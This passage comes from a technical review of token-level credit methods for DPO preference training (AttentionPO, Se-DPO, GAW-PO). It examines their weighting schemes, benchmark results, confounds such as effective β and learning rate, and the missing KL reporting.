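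It is less clear why attention works. The tokens given the most weight include "Yes", "No", "True" and "doesn". An answer could plausibly go wrong at these words, but a model might also attend to such words when it is about to state a verdict. Weights from the middle layers did worse than those from the first and last layers, and Huang and colleagues do not establish why.

### Credit that changes during training

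Zhao and colleagues argue that a token's credit should be proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise in the estimate of that reward. Under their assumptions, this gives the least noisy weighted sum for a fixed amount of signal. They can't observe either quantity, so they use the size of the token's implicit reward in place of the true reward's size, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution in place of the noise variance. A small neural network, trained with the policy on the same loss, converts these two numbers into the token's credit.

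The network can lower the loss without changing the policy by shifting credit to tokens with large log-ratios. In the Canberra example, giving all the credit to the name would raise the weighted sum from 3.82 to about 19. Keeping the average credit at 1 stops the network from raising every weight, but it doesn't prevent this concentration. The effect resembles that of a larger β on that response, so part of Se-DPO's gain could come from a different effective β.

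Zhao and colleagues also found that the important tokens change during training. In a separate run, only about a third of the tokens with the highest credit at an early checkpoint were still in the top fifth at the end. They therefore compared Se-DPO with a version that calculates credit once and then freezes it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 40.8% for DPO, 41.2% for frozen credit and 50.6% for Se-DPO.

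The frozen version is a weak test of fixed weights because it uses credit computed about 4% of the way through training, when the learning rate is still warming up and the log-ratios are close to zero. Training with fixed credit saved from the end of an earlier run would show whether continual updating is necessary.

Despite the chat gains, the same model scored 6.9 on MT-Bench after Se-DPO, compared with 8.2 after DPO and 7.9 before training. In the other Llama-3-8B run, trained on labels from a different reward model, Se-DPO scored above 9 out of 10 for writing and roleplay but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. Training with Se-DPO took about 7% longer than with DPO.

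### Protecting useful parts of a rejected response

A rejected response may contain correct facts or sound intermediate steps, and DPO penalizes those along with the errors. For each token in a rejected response, *GAW-PO* computes the gradient that would make the token more likely. It compares this gradient with the gradient for the paired chosen response and with the average gradient over all chosen responses. If the token's gradient is similar in direction to either one, suppressing the token would probably also suppress something useful, so *GAW-PO* gives the token less weight.

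The weights run from 0.27 to 0.73 and average 0.489, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The method therefore roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses overall, as well as redistributing it. With R_w and R_l as the log-ratios of the two responses, a uniform weight of 0.489 on the rejected one gives

R_w − 0.489R_l = 0.489(R_w − R_l) + 0.511R_w.

The first part is DPO's margin with a smaller multiplier, and the second rewards making the chosen response more likely. If the log-probability of each response falls by 10 nats, DPO's margin stays the same, but this sum falls by 5.1 and the loss rises. The change should therefore discourage the policy from moving probability away from both responses to unlabeled text.

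*GAW-PO* tests this possibility with two controls at β = 0.002, averaging three runs of each. One gives every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other assigns random weights between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks (%) | HumanEval+, coding (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 47.8 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| Uniform | 45.7 | 62.4 | 76.7 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 76.6 |

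At this β, plain DPO lost almost all its performance. Halving the penalty uniformly was enough to prevent the collapse, and the gradient-based weights added another 2.1 points, mostly from coding; mathematics didn't benefit. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters for some tasks, but most of the extra stability probably comes from the weaker penalty. DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen response would be another useful baseline, since the formula above contains a similar term.

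Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. The weights stay fixed, so later runs on the same data can reuse them.

### Was KL measured and the baseline tuned?

Zeng and colleagues plot quality against KL, but the papers on Se-DPO, AttentionPO and GAW-PO don't report realized KL, so we can't tell from their scores whether the methods improve the tradeoff or only change how far the policy drifts from the reference model. The omission matters more here than for many DPO variants because uneven token weights change the implicit reward even when the policy and β stay the same.

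The baselines vary in quality. Huang and colleagues tried four values of β from 0.001 to 0.02 for AttentionPO and compared it with DPO models that the SimPO researchers had tuned separately. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.01 for their 8B models, took the DPO settings from *TGDPO*, and reported no search over β for either method.

In GAW-PO's main comparison, DPO and GAW-PO both used β = 0.1, but GAW-PO's learning rate was five times higher than DPO's 2 × 10⁻⁶. The one-point gain in the earlier table could therefore come from the learning rate.

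The GAW-PO sweep is fairer, since both methods used the higher learning rate at seven values of β. GAW-PO at β = 0.002 beat DPO at every value tested. However, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by 5.8 points, about six times its lead over DPO in the main comparison. The weights seem to help largely by making a very small β usable. A lower learning rate might also have made plain DPO more stable at that β, but the sweep didn't vary the learning rate.
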